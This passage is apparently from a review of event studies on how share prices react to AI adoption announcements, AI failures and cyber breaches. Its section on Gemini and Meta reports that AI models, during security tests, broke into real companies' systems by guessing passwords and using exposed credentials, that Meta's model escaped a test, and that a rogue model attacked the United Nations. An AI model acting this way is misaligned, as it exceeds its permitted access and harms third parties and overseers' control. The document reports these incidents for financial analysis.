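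Firms that waited also seem to have done better. The European reactions improved after ChatGPT's release, and early adopters in Britain suffered significant losses. Kurter and Bhatti see this as tentative evidence that firms benefit from letting others adopt first. If so, investors weren't pushing companies to deploy AI as early as possible, at least before nearly everyone was doing it.

A company's ability to sell the product may also matter. In the American product sample, companies with powerful marketing departments did about 0.7 percentage points better than companies with weak ones, a difference of roughly $790 million for the average firm. A department's power was judged by the number, rank and pay of marketing executives in top management.

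### Specific and vague plans in company filings

Companies also discuss AI in their annual reports. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (Basnet, Elias and colleagues, 2025) searched the business descriptions in the annual reports of 2,615 US companies from 2005 to 2018 for 18 terms, such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". Two people classified each mention, and a third settled any disagreement.

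A mention counted as actionable if it came with a detailed plan for using the technology, speculative if the plan was unclear, and irrelevant if it had little to do with the company's business. Each report then received a single label, and one actionable mention was enough to make the whole report actionable.

The researchers measured the effect as the change in Tobin's Q over the following year. Tobin's Q is the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, so it rises when investors value the company more highly relative to the assets in its accounts. The table shows the change associated with each type of statement, after controlling for company size, growth, debt, cash and profitability.

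| Statement introduced | Number | Change in Tobin's Q | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable, with no AI mention the year before | 182 | +5.5% | 0.035 |
| All actionable, including upgrades from vaguer statements | 202 | +4.7% | 0.049 |
| Speculative | 92 | +2.1% | 0.490 |
| Irrelevant | 79 | +4.7% | 0.256 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no true effect. Only the estimates for actionable statements have p-values below 0.05, so Basnet and colleagues conclude that investors can tell real AI plans from empty talk.

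The table doesn't support that conclusion. The estimate for irrelevant statements is the same as the estimate for all actionable ones, but it is less precise, and so not significant, because there were fewer irrelevant statements. The gap between new actionable statements and speculative ones is 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points if the two estimates are independent. Investors may well distinguish between the types, but these figures can't show it. The figures therefore don't establish whether a company gains from AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated claims about its use of AI.

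Basnet and colleagues also calculated CAR[-1,+1] around the reports' filing date and found no noticeable effect of introducing AI terms. The annual gain must therefore have built up at other times, perhaps because investors learned of the projects from other sources or because these companies were also doing other things that investors liked.

Accounting could explain part of the rise in Tobin's Q. After actionable statements, annual research and development spending rose by about 3.4% of the company's assets. US accounting rules treat most of this spending as an immediate expense, which reduces book value. If investors value the research at exactly what it cost, market value stays the same while book value falls, so Tobin's Q rises by up to 3.5% even though shareholders are no richer.

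Research spending rose after actionable statements but did not rise significantly after speculative or irrelevant ones, which suggests that actionable statements usually describe real projects. Sales per employee also rose two to four years after an actionable statement, but only at companies that spent more on research. That result was significant only at the 10% level.

### Companies that AI seems to threaten

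A manager may also announce AI projects out of fear that investors will otherwise expect AI to hurt the company. Investors gave managers good reason for that fear in early 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been promoting its AI as a way to modernise software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that still runs many banking systems. IBM earns money from such systems, and its share price then had its steepest one-day fall since 2000, according to Reuters.

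In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) studied how far the damage spread. The sample has eight companies that maintain or replace old software, including IBM, Accenture and Oracle, and sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on that software. Gong measured their abnormal returns against seven other technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, instead of a broad index.

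| Group | Around January 27 | Around February 24 | Around March 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight software service companies | −2.22% | −6.39% | −0.04% |
| Sixteen financial companies | −0.97% | −2.61% | −3.06% |

The table gives the average CAR[-1,+1] around three dates. Anthropic held a webinar about AI for service companies on January 27 and published a report on AI and jobs on March 5. Gong chose February 24 as the date when the COBOL news had clearly reached investors, but the service companies lost only 0.92% over [0,+1]. About 5.5 points of their 6.39-point fall came on February 23, when CNBC covered the story, so that day is the better choice for day 0.

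The service companies' loss is more than four standard errors from zero, but that overstates the certainty, because similar companies often fall together for other reasons, such as a poor outlook for technology spending. One company can also move the average substantially. If IBM alone fell 12%, the eight-company average would drop by 1.5 percentage points.

The financial companies also fell relative to the comparison group, which is harder to explain because cheaper modernisation should help a bank that runs on COBOL. Gong suggests that by March investors were thinking about the cost of reorganising around AI. Alternatively, bank shares may have been falling for unrelated reasons, or the seven technology companies may have been rising. Gong calls the analysis exploratory, and Cohn and colleagues showed that comparisons between groups of firms on a single day often produce false positives.

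News of cheaper AI also helped its likely users when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-source model. Companies with high exposure to generative AI gained an average of 1.2% relative to those with low exposure, while the share prices of AI providers and their hardware suppliers fell.

The share price falls in February 2026 were far larger than the typical reaction to an adoption announcement. A manager could reasonably conclude that investors punish companies that AI might replace more than they reward companies that use it. That belief could push companies to deploy AI even if announcements bring no gain on average. But there is little evidence that announcing an AI project protects a company from such falls. IBM's shares fell even though it had been selling its own AI products for more than a decade.

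Basnet and colleagues ran the closest test, comparing companies with others in their industry. Companies that made only speculative statements after competitors had published actionable plans had a Tobin's Q 0.34 lower than otherwise expected, against a sample average of 2.03, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. They also say that investors penalised companies that stayed silent, but the estimated loss for silent companies whose competitors had actionable plans was only 0.03 to 0.05 and not significant.

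### Announcements that mention safeguards

None of these studies tests whether investors respond differently when a company says how it will make its AI safe or secure. A direct test would compare announcements that describe safeguards, such as independent testing or limits on what the system may do, with similar announcements that don't. The studies also don't measure how the share price reacts when a company delays an AI launch for further testing, which would show more directly whether investors punish caution.

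Keil and colleagues come closest. They found that mentioning European Union rules such as the AI Act had no significant effect on returns. But a mention may both reassure investors about safety and remind them of the cost of compliance. The test is also weak. Assuming daily noise of 1.5%, if half of the 526 announcements mentioned the rules, average returns with and without a mention would have had to differ by about 0.44 percentage points to be significant. If only 50 did, the difference would have had to be about 0.76 points.

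Kurter and Bhatti tested whether the stock market's reaction to AI adoption announcements by British companies was related to the companies' cyber risk ratings, which assess how exposed a company is to attack. A new AI system can give attackers another way in, so investors who worried about this should have responded less favourably to announcements from companies with poor ratings. The study found no significant relationship. This could mean that investors give AI security risk too little weight, or that the risk is small compared with the value of these companies. With 138 announcements split evenly between good and bad ratings, a difference of less than about half a percentage point would not have been significant.

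Event studies are unlikely to show whether investors value ordinary precautions. A safeguard that costs $4 million and saves shareholders $6 million would add $2 million to a firm's value, or 0.02% if the firm is worth $10 billion. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a researcher would need more than 260,000 announcements with such a safeguard and as many without. For a safeguard worth 0.5% of the firm's value, about 420 of each would be enough. Researchers could avoid the noise in share prices by running an experiment that shows professional investors the same AI announcement with and without a paragraph about safety testing and asks them what the company is worth.

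## Event studies and single cases of AI failures

Researchers have studied how AI failures affect share prices much less than they have studied the effects of adoption announcements. Two papers from 2024 estimate average losses, and most of the other evidence comes from single cases, especially at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Average losses after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examines 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and finds that they reduced the companies' market value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures led to larger losses than older ones. Failures of accuracy caused the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order.

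For firms with fairly stable stock prices, the average loss across 120 failures must reach about 0.5% over three days to be statistically significant, so the loss is probably not tiny.

A failure that costs $50 million takes 5% off the value of a $1 billion firm but only 0.05% off that of a $100 billion firm, so larger percentage losses at small firms don't mean that investors judge them more harshly.

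The growing losses are evidence against the idea that investors have become used to AI failures and now ignore them. But companies have also come to rely on AI for more of their business, so a similar failure may cost them more than it once did. The sample also ends before the paper's publication in November 2024, so it doesn't cover the AI agents that companies have deployed since then.

The ranking by type fits the idea that investors count only the harm that reaches shareholders. Customers have a reason to stop paying for a system that gives wrong answers. But if a hiring tool treats applicants unfairly, the applicants bear most of the harm, and the employer may not lose any money. The sample is small for such comparisons. With 30 failures of each type and the same daily noise, the average losses of two types would have to differ by 1.3 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable.

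In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a far larger loss for five US banks and financial services firms that had AI incidents. The firms' average short-term CAR was −21.04%. The rest of the financial industry also seemed to suffer, losing 0.13% over three days.

Ordinary noise is unlikely to explain an average fall of 21%. Even if the five firms were as volatile as the average US share in Kothari and Warner's data, the standard error of their average CAR would be only 4.1% over three days, or 7.5% over ten. However, one firm could account for most of the loss. For example, the average would be −21% if four firms had CARs of −5% and the fifth had a CAR of about −85%.

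The AI incidents alone are also unlikely to have caused losses this large. At that rate, a bank worth $50 billion would have lost more than $10 billion, far more than most software errors could cost it. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flows than other firms. The incidents may have weakened the firms, but firms already in trouble may also have had more incidents, perhaps because they spent less on testing. In that case, their shares could have been falling for reasons unrelated to AI. Five firms are too few to separate these explanations, and their average loss can't reliably predict what a healthy bank would lose.

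The industry's loss of 0.13% is even weaker evidence. If a portfolio of financial shares has daily noise of 0.5%, its average three-day return around five events has a standard error of 0.39%, three times the estimated loss. Adding hundreds of banks to the portfolio wouldn't reduce that error much, because their shares move together on the same five dates.

Better evidence that AI can cost banks money comes from their operational losses, not their share prices. *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?* (Mihov and McLemore, 2025) summarises a paper, co-written by McLemore, that uses data on employees with AI skills to measure AI investment at large US banking organisations. Banks that invested more had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures. The extra losses included rare, severe events as well as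 small, frequent ones, and were larger at banks with weak risk management. Shareholders therefore have a cost to price in, although the banks may still profit from AI overall.

### What incident databases leave out

Researchers could try to build a larger sample from public databases of AI incidents, but most entries would be hard to use in a share-price study. No large study of this kind based on them appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

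The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups them by theme, with 27 on scams and impersonation, 25 on political influence campaigns and 12 on sexual imagery, which together make up 43% of the total. Many of these entries don't identify the company whose AI made the fake content, so there is no share price to examine.

When a listed company is responsible for an incident, it is often too large for the incident to matter. At least eight of the 18 entries about robots and other physical systems involve robotaxis from Waymo and Zoox, which belong to Alphabet and Amazon. An incident is more likely to matter to Serve Robotics, a small listed company. One of its delivery robots crashed into a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, but a broken bus shelter costs little even for a company of that size.

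The dates can also mislead, because the database records when an incident happened, not when investors heard about it. One entry from mid-2026 is dated February 2023, when Google's earthquake alerts reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey. A researcher who used that date as day 0 would probably measure the share price before investors knew about the failure.

The number of entries also does not show how often AI fails. The mid-2026 batch has many entries about Kosovo because Atherton searched that country's press for older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as rates of harm.

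The other main collections also depend on the press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on three of them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD's) AI Incidents Monitor. All three contain only incidents that appeared in the news, so they leave out faults that companies found and fixed privately. Press attention also changes over time. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If the press now ignores minor failures that it would once have reported, recent failures in a sample will look more costly than older ones even if investors react to failures the same way as before.

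AI failures at financial firms are easy to miss. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors by AI systems since 2010, none of which appeared in four prominent AI incident databases. To make up for the shortage of data, the study generated 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on the 20 real ones, but synthetic incidents can't show how share prices react. Oxford Economics' *Measuring AI incidents and impacts in the US financial sector* also points to a lack of transparency about incidents in US finance. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) concludes that nobody knows the total cost of AI incidents in any sector, because nobody tracks them consistently.

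These gaps can bias an average loss in either direction. If 100 of 1,000 failures at listed firms cost shareholders 3% each and the other 900 cost them nothing, the true average loss is 0.3%. But if reporters cover all the costly failures and only a tenth of the others, a researcher will find 190 failures with an average loss of 1.6%, more than five times the true figure. If companies hide their worst failures, the measured average will be too low.

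### Alphabet and the Bard error

Journalists often pick single cases because the share price fell, which is an even stronger form of selection. Suppose a set of AI failures had no effect on prices, and the firms' daily abnormal returns were random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5%. If journalists reported only the failures that coincided with an abnormal fall of more than 2%, the average reported fall would be 2.7%.

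The best-known case is the fall in Alphabet's shares on February 8, 2023. An advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot, included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Reuters reported the mistake that day. The shares closed 7.7% lower, while the S&P 500 lost 1.1%. Popular lists such as DigitalDefynd's *Top 40 AI Disasters* (2026) still attribute a $100 billion loss of shareholder value to a single wrong chatbot answer.

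A fall of that size relative to the market is unlikely to be chance. If the standard deviation of daily noise was 1.5%, the fall was more than four times that. But correcting a false sentence about a telescope costs a search company almost nothing. The day before the fall, Microsoft had unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, and Google presented its own plans at an event in Paris on the day of the fall. Investors had good reason to fear that Google was losing its lead in search, and the mistake added to the evidence.

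Bard's error is therefore weak evidence of how investors price AI safety risk. Google's share price might have fallen almost as far if the company had shown an accurate but unimpressive chatbot, and might have barely moved if a chatbot with no serious rival had made the same mistake. In either case, the size of the loss would depend on how much profit investors expected Google to lose to competitors.

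### Gemini and Meta's similar case

A more serious failure at the same company seems to have had much less effect. On Friday, September 18, 2026, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies during a test in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models, had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. A real company had the same name, and Gemini had internet access that Irregular hadn't meant to provide. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found login details in a public repository.

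According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Google also said the break-ins caused no damage and that it didn't consider them misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

*Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) claims that investors did not react to the hack. The article was published on a Saturday, when US exchanges were closed. If the news broke after Friday's close, investors had not yet had a chance to trade on it.

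The following week is more informative. *Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own* (Terzo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares were down 3.8% for the week at Wednesday's close. Most of that loss came on Wednesday, when the shares fell 3.4%, according to StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Down Today* (2026). If the week's loss is measured from Friday's close, the shares lost only about 0.4% on Monday and Tuesday combined.

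The result thus depends on the window. An event study that counted Monday and Tuesday would show a loss of about 0.4% before adjusting for the market, and adding Wednesday would raise it to 3.8%. Neither loss would be statistically significant for a single firm with daily noise of 1.5%. StockStory linked Wednesday's fall to Meta's approaching conference and to cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not to the break-ins.

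Adjusting for the market is difficult too. On Monday the Nasdaq rose 599 points, or more than 2%, to a record. *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High* (Venema, 2026) links that day's surge in chip stocks to optimism about Muse, Meta's new AI agent. If Alphabet's shares were roughly flat, they lagged the Nasdaq by about two percentage points. But investors might have marked Alphabet down because Muse competes with Google search, regardless of what Gemini had done in May.

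A tiny reaction could also be correct. Alphabet was worth about $4.1 trillion, so if the break-ins cost it $50 million in repairs and legal work, its shares should have fallen by about 0.001%. If the break-ins also led investors to think a serious accident costing shareholders $200 billion was one percentage point more likely, the shares should have lost another $2 billion, or 0.05%. That is about a hundredth of the smallest loss an event study of one such firm could detect.

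There are two further reasons to expect little movement in Google's share price. First, anyone who followed the industry could have expected the news, since Google was one of the last major developers to disclose such an incident. Second, the incident is evidence that Google's model is good at hacking. Terzo suggests that this could help Google sell cybersecurity products, and that the extra sales might outweigh the damage to its reputation.

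Google's delay in confirming the break-ins is harder to excuse. Irregular says it told the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only in mid-September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. For about seven weeks, Alphabet's share price couldn't reflect the break-ins unless investors had guessed that they had happened.

Meta had already disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models, also during a test by Irregular. That disclosure may have been a better test of investors' reactions because it surprised them more. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported such incidents, but neither was publicly traded at the time, which left Meta and Alphabet as the two large listed developers in the group. Averaging their reactions would reduce the loss needed for statistical significance only from 5.1% to 3.6%.

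The two disclosures aren't independent either. When Meta admitted that its model had escaped from one of Irregular's tests, investors had reason to suspect that Google's had too. Any loss to Alphabet's shareholders may have begun that day, weeks before Google's own disclosure.

A researcher who compared Meta with Alphabet, or with an index of AI companies, would then understate the damage, because the same news would have lowered those stocks too. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes the opposite problem. If bad news about the chipmaker Intel raises the stock price of its rival AMD, an industry index that includes AMD rises, and Intel's loss relative to the index looks too large.

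Some AI failures may frighten investors about the whole market. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) reports that US stocks fell on September 28, 2026, when investors were worried about both the war with Iran and a rogue OpenAI model that had attacked the United Nations. There is no clean way to divide the fall between the two worries. An event study of individual firms would also miss much of the AI effect, because the market model subtracts whatever moves all shares together. The method is therefore least useful for accidents that would hurt the most companies.

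### Alphabet's fall in October 2026

Investors reacted far more strongly to disappointing profits. On October 29, 2026, the day after Alphabet published its quarterly results, its Class A shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day drop ever (Fortune, *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years*, 2026). *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) puts the loss of market value at nearly $500 billion.

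| Date | News | Alphabet shares | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 8, 2023 | Bard's error, a day after Microsoft's launch | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.6 points |
| September 23, 2026 | Cheaper rival models, three trading days after the Gemini news | −3.4% | −0.7% | −2.7 points |
| October 29, 2026 | Weak quarterly results | −12.6% | −0.3% | −12.3 points |

The last column is a rough abnormal return that assumes Alphabet normally moves one for one with the index. For October, it slightly understates how far Alphabet lagged the market, because Alphabet is a large part of the S&P 500 and pulled the index down. Four out of five companies in the index rose that day. If Alphabet made up 5% of the index, the other companies gained about 0.35% on average, and Alphabet lagged them by almost 13 percentage points.

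Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, 30% less than the roughly $3.01 analysts had expected, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Revenue grew 25%, but less than analysts had forecast. The company had also spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in three months, which increased doubts about whether its AI investments would pay off. Whether investors reward AI spending evidently depends on its results.

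Investors who priced both events correctly could have produced both this fall and the quiet days after the Gemini news, so the contrast can't prove that investors care about profits and ignore safety. A 30% shortfall in earnings, if permanent, could justify a fall of about 30% in the share price, so the 12.6% fall implies that investors expected much of the shortfall to be temporary. A correct response to the break-ins might have been a few hundredths of a percent, which would look almost the same as no response.

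Alphabet's share price also doesn't reflect any costs to others. Google said there was no damage, but the three companies may have investigated the break-ins at their own expense.

Whether or not the market was right, a manager who follows the share price can see the danger of missing a profit forecast much more easily than the danger of skipping a month of safety tests.

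## Event studies of cyber breaches

Companies have been reporting cyber breaches for much longer than AI failures, so researchers have many more breaches to study. Ostertág and Stanek, in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, cite a 2016 review of 37 papers, most of which found a statistically significant effect on share prices. Breaches are also the events most similar to AI security failures. For example, a thief could get the same account details by tricking a bank's chatbot as by breaking into its database.

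### Estimates from 2003 to 2021

The first estimates used few cases. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) studied 43 security breaches that newspapers reported at US companies between 1995 and 2000. They found only limited evidence that share prices fell overall, but a highly significant fall when intruders reached confidential data. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) reports that only 11 of the breaches were of that kind. With 11 events, the average three-day loss must reach about 1.5% to be statistically significant, even for stable firms with daily noise of 1.5% in their returns. Many share prices were far from stable in the late 1990s, which raises that threshold.

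Other early studies had conflicting results. *Investigating the Impact of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches on Organizational Performance* (Ko, Osei-Bryson and Dorantes, 2007) lists one that found an average loss of 2.1% within two days of 66 breaches, and another that found no loss after 186 virus attacks. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) also found no significant loss, even after splitting its sample by type of breach, type of firm and period.

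Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) tried to settle the question with a longer period and a more elaborate market model. They found a significant loss overall, with the largest losses from attacks on availability, which stop customers or staff from using a system. The same three researchers, with a fourth, wrote the 2003 study that had pointed to confidential data.

They also found that losses became much smaller after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They suggested that companies had become better at recovering from breaches and that investors no longer expected many customers to leave. If customers had become more forgiving, a smaller fall in the share price was correct, even if breaches did just as much harm to the people whose data was stolen.

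Later studies used larger samples. Johnson, Kang and Lawson (2017), whose results Maréchal and colleagues summarise, found an average CAR of about −0.37% for data breaches at listed US companies. Losses were greater for breaches resulting from payment card fraud and grew with the size of the card breach. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, found a loss of 0.23% at the first news of 152 incidents between 2000 and 2007.

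The most thorough of these studies is *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021). It covers attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders used hacking or malicious software to take personal information. The researchers checked each announcement date against newswires. For 165 attacks, the average CAR[-1,+1] was −0.84%. The average target was worth $58.93 billion, so their 2018 working paper, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, puts the typical loss at $495 million.

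The choice of incidents probably explains much of the gap between −0.37% and −0.84%. Johnson and colleagues included lost laptops and mistakes by employees, while Kamiya and colleagues counted only break-ins by outsiders. Hackers have usually gone looking for the data, which a laptop thief may not want.

The type of data stolen also seems to matter. In a 2020 presentation of the study by Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, the 118 attacks that exposed financial information, such as card or social security numbers, brought an average loss of 1.09%. The other 47 brought an average loss of 0.23%, which was not significant. The difference was not significant either, but it grew to 1.8 percentage points and became significant after the researchers controlled for firm characteristics.

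| Study | Incidents | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 43 security breaches, 1995–2000 | Clear only for confidential data |
| Tanimura and Wehrly | 152 losses of confidential information, 2000–2007 | 0.23% |
| Johnson and colleagues | Data breaches of all kinds at US firms | 0.37% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 outside attacks on personal data, 2005–2017 | 0.84% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 cyber incidents, 2012–2022 | 0.74% or 0.89%, depending on the benchmark |

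### How the corrections change the verdict

The last study in the table reports a loss of the usual size but concludes it may be due to chance. Maréchal and colleagues started with 106,248 newswire headlines about cybercrime. They filtered these by language, country and keyword, used a language model to pick out headlines that reported an actual incident, and checked the remaining few hundred by hand. After dropping very small companies and firms that sell cybersecurity, they were left with 167 incidents at 73 North American companies.

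The paper's headline figure is an average three-day return of −0.89%, after subtracting only each share's own average return. This does not adjust for market movements on those days. With a standard model that accounts for the market, firm size and whether a share is cheap relative to its book value, the average loss was 0.74%.

They ran the full set of corrections only on the 126 incidents at companies with complete price data from December 2013 to October 2022. The average loss in this group was 0.84% with the same model. The table shows how the corrections change the test statistic, which must be below −1.96 for significance at the 5% level.

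| Test | Statistic | Probability of a result this extreme if incidents had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −2.58 | 1% |
| Corrected for correlation between firms | −2.10 | 4% |
| Corrected for correlation and for volatility around the event | −1.23 | 22% |

The correction for volatility overturns the result. The gap between the last two statistics implies that abnormal returns were about 1.7 times as spread out around the incidents as on ordinary days. Some companies' share prices fell sharply after an incident, while others rose.

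The correction for correlation is harder to justify here, because Kolari and Pynnönen designed it for events that share a date, and most of these incidents happened on different days. Without the correction, the final statistic would be between about −1.5 and −1.95, depending on whether the formula counts the 48 companies or the 126 incidents. The loss would still not be significant at the 5% level, though it might come very close.

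The corrections change the conclusion for the full sample of 167 incidents less than the paper implies. The paper describes the uncorrected losses as significant at well below the 1% level, but the test statistic for that sample was only −1.86 before any correction and −0.70 after both.

The corrections don't change the estimated average loss, but they widen the uncertainty around it. A corrected statistic of −1.23 and an average of −0.84% imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.2% to +0.5%, so the data are compatible with breaches costing shareholders nothing or more than twice the usual estimate. Anticipation also explains little of the small average. If investors give a company a 5% chance of a breach in the coming year, its price already reflects only a twentieth of the loss, though several studies find that shares exposed to cyber risk carry a risk premium, an extra expected return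 that lowers their price today.

Maréchal and colleagues found that data breaches stood out from other incidents, with a loss of about 1.3%. The loss was significant only at the 10% level, or at the 5% level when they estimated all the companies' returns jointly. They tested eleven types of incident, so there was a 43% chance that at least one would reach the 5% level even if none had an effect. But the result is more credible than that suggests, because Campbell and colleagues and Kamiya and colleagues had also found that losses depended on whether data was stolen.

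The estimated loss of 5.2% in health care is less reliable, with a test statistic of only −1.59. Maréchal and colleagues put the total loss at $12 billion and the average at $1.2 billion, which implies about ten incidents, so a single 30% fall would have moved the average by about three percentage points. Under the joint method, the estimate for health care became positive, at 1.4%, but data breaches at health care companies had an additional loss of 7.1%. Adding the relevant figures gives a loss of 5% to 7% for a health care data breach under either method. A large loss is plausible because patient records are sensitive and the law protects them strictly, but ten incidents are too few to establish it.

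Averages also hide how uneven the losses are. The average data breach in this sample cost shareholders $1.9 billion, but the median breach cost $105 million. A manager who looks at the typical breach will therefore find much less cause for concern than one who looks at the total cost of all breaches.

### Short and long windows

Share prices sometimes seem to recover from a breach within days. Acquisti and colleagues found a significant fall on the day of the announcement, which grew the next day and then shrank until it was no longer significant. *Security Breaches Don't Affect Stock Price* (Dissent, 2018) reports a study by Russell Lange and Eric Burger in which breached companies trailed their peers by 1.13% after three days but were 0.05% ahead by the fourteenth. *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) covers 58 companies' first breaches and reports a significant fall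 only on the day after the announcement.

Share prices can also move before the official news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Shareholder Perspective on Security Breaches* (2019) summarises a study of breaches from 2005 to 2017, in which prices typically fell before the announcement and rose after it, often by more than they had fallen. One would expect this pattern if news of a breach leaked and investors at first feared something worse. But in the data of Maréchal and colleagues, prices rose before the incident and fell for up to three days after it. The cumulative return over eleven days was zero because the earlier rise offset the fall, not because prices recovered afterwards.

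The newest sample points to larger losses. Ostertág and Stanek collected 48 reports of serious cyber incidents that US companies had filed with the stock market regulator by June 2025. On average, the companies' shares trailed their sector by 3.1% after five days, 4.9% after ten and 4.2% after twenty. The reported spread in returns implies that the first two figures are statistically significant and the third is not, assuming the reports are independent. They are not fully independent, because updated reports count as new events and one manufacturer appears three times.

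A few failing companies also pull these averages down. One of them, Meta Materials, lost nearly 62% for reasons not directly linked to its cyber incident, and that loss alone lowered the ten-day average by about 1.3 percentage points. However, the averages may also understate losses, because the researchers measured returns from the closing price on the day of the report, which leaves out any fall that day.

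The losses look even larger over a full year. *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches* (Lending, Minnick and Schorno, 2018) found a one-year buy-and-hold abnormal return of −3.5%, meaning that breached companies' shares returned 3.5 percentage points less than a benchmark. It also found that breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies lost sales. *Market Price Effects of Data Security Breaches* (Morse, Raval and Wingender, 2011) also found negative abnormal returns, which persisted for several years.

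If a breach costs shareholders 3.5% but the price falls only 0.8% in the first three days, investors initially underprice the damage by more than three quarters. A manager who watched the first week's price would then greatly underestimate the cost of breaches.

Over a year, small errors in the benchmark can produce the same pattern. If the benchmark overstates a company's normal return by 0.01 percentage points a day, the error is only 0.03 percentage points over three days, but 2.5 over 250 trading days, which is most of the reported loss. Such errors are likely because breached companies aren't typical. Kamiya and colleagues found that hackers more often succeeded against large companies with high market values relative to their assets, and such companies' shares have often earned lower returns for reasons unrelated to security.

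Noise also grows with the length of the window. A share with daily noise of 1.5% has yearly noise of about 24%, so even for stable companies, a loss of 3.5% is statistically significant only with about 176 independent breaches. Two breaches three months apart have one-year windows that overlap by nine months, so anything that affects both companies in those months, such as a slump in retail, is counted twice.

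Studies of companies' accounts after breaches have found mixed results. Ko and colleagues followed companies for four quarters after a breach and found that they did better on most performance measures than similar companies without one. Tosun found no significant change in performance up to five years later, although breached companies changed their research spending, dividends and executive pay. Kamiya and colleagues found that sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to similar companies after attacks that exposed financial information, though the result was significant only at the 10% level. The long-run evidence is compatible with investors underreacting to breaches but is too inconsistent to prove that they do.

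### Market losses and direct costs

Another way to look for underpricing is to compare the fall in market value with the breach's cash cost to the company. Maréchal and colleagues report that Romanosky (2016) analysed more than 12,000 cyber incidents and found an average cost of $6 million and a median of $170,000, about what a typical firm spends on computer security in a year. Romanosky's work suggests that companies which spend modestly on security may be acting sensibly, because their breaches cost them little.

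For a company worth $58.93 billion, $6 million is 0.01% of its value. If only direct costs mattered, the correct price reaction to most breaches at large companies would be too small for an event study to detect. A loss of 0.84% is more than 80 times that $6 million. The comparison is loose, because Romanosky's incidents need not have involved companies of that size, but it suggests that investors subtract more than the direct costs.

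Reputational loss is the part of a fall in market value that exceeds fines, damages and repair costs. Kamiya and colleagues estimate that it made up 99% of the $104 billion in market value lost in 75 attacks. That share is too high because only 21 of the 75 companies had published their costs, and the calculation counts the other 54 as having paid nothing. For the 21 alone, the reputational share was about 93%.

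The other reason is selection, since the 75 attacks include only those after which the share price fell. If breaches had no effect, about half the share prices would still fall by chance. With a standard deviation of 2.6% in three-day returns, the average loss among the companies whose shares fell would be 2.1%, or $1.2 billion for a company worth $58.93 billion. Kamiya and colleagues report an average loss of $1.4 billion for the 75 attacks, so chance could account for most of it.

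A fairer comparison also includes attacks followed by a rise in market value. The average loss across all attacks is $495 million, while the 21 companies that published their direct costs reported about $57 million per attack. Investors still seem to subtract nearly nine times the direct cost, although the corrections that Maréchal and colleagues applied would leave considerable doubt about the $495 million estimate.

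Tanimura and Wehrly, by contrast, found that direct costs explained the whole fall in market value when companies lost customers' information. They found a reputational loss only when companies lost information about their own employees. The average fall in their sample was 0.23%, which left much less to attribute to reputation.

In the model of Kamiya and colleagues, a breach should not harm a sound company's reputation if everyone already knew how likely it was. The company should lose only the cost of the damage. If its value falls by more than that, customers or investors have learned that the company is less secure than they believed. Consistent with this, the excess loss was greater where sales growth fell more, and smaller where the board had paid attention to risk before the attack. Morse and colleagues also found that investors punished a breach more heavily if reasonable precautions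 would have prevented it. Managers who follow the share price therefore have some reason to take precautions, at least against the kinds of breach that investors understand.

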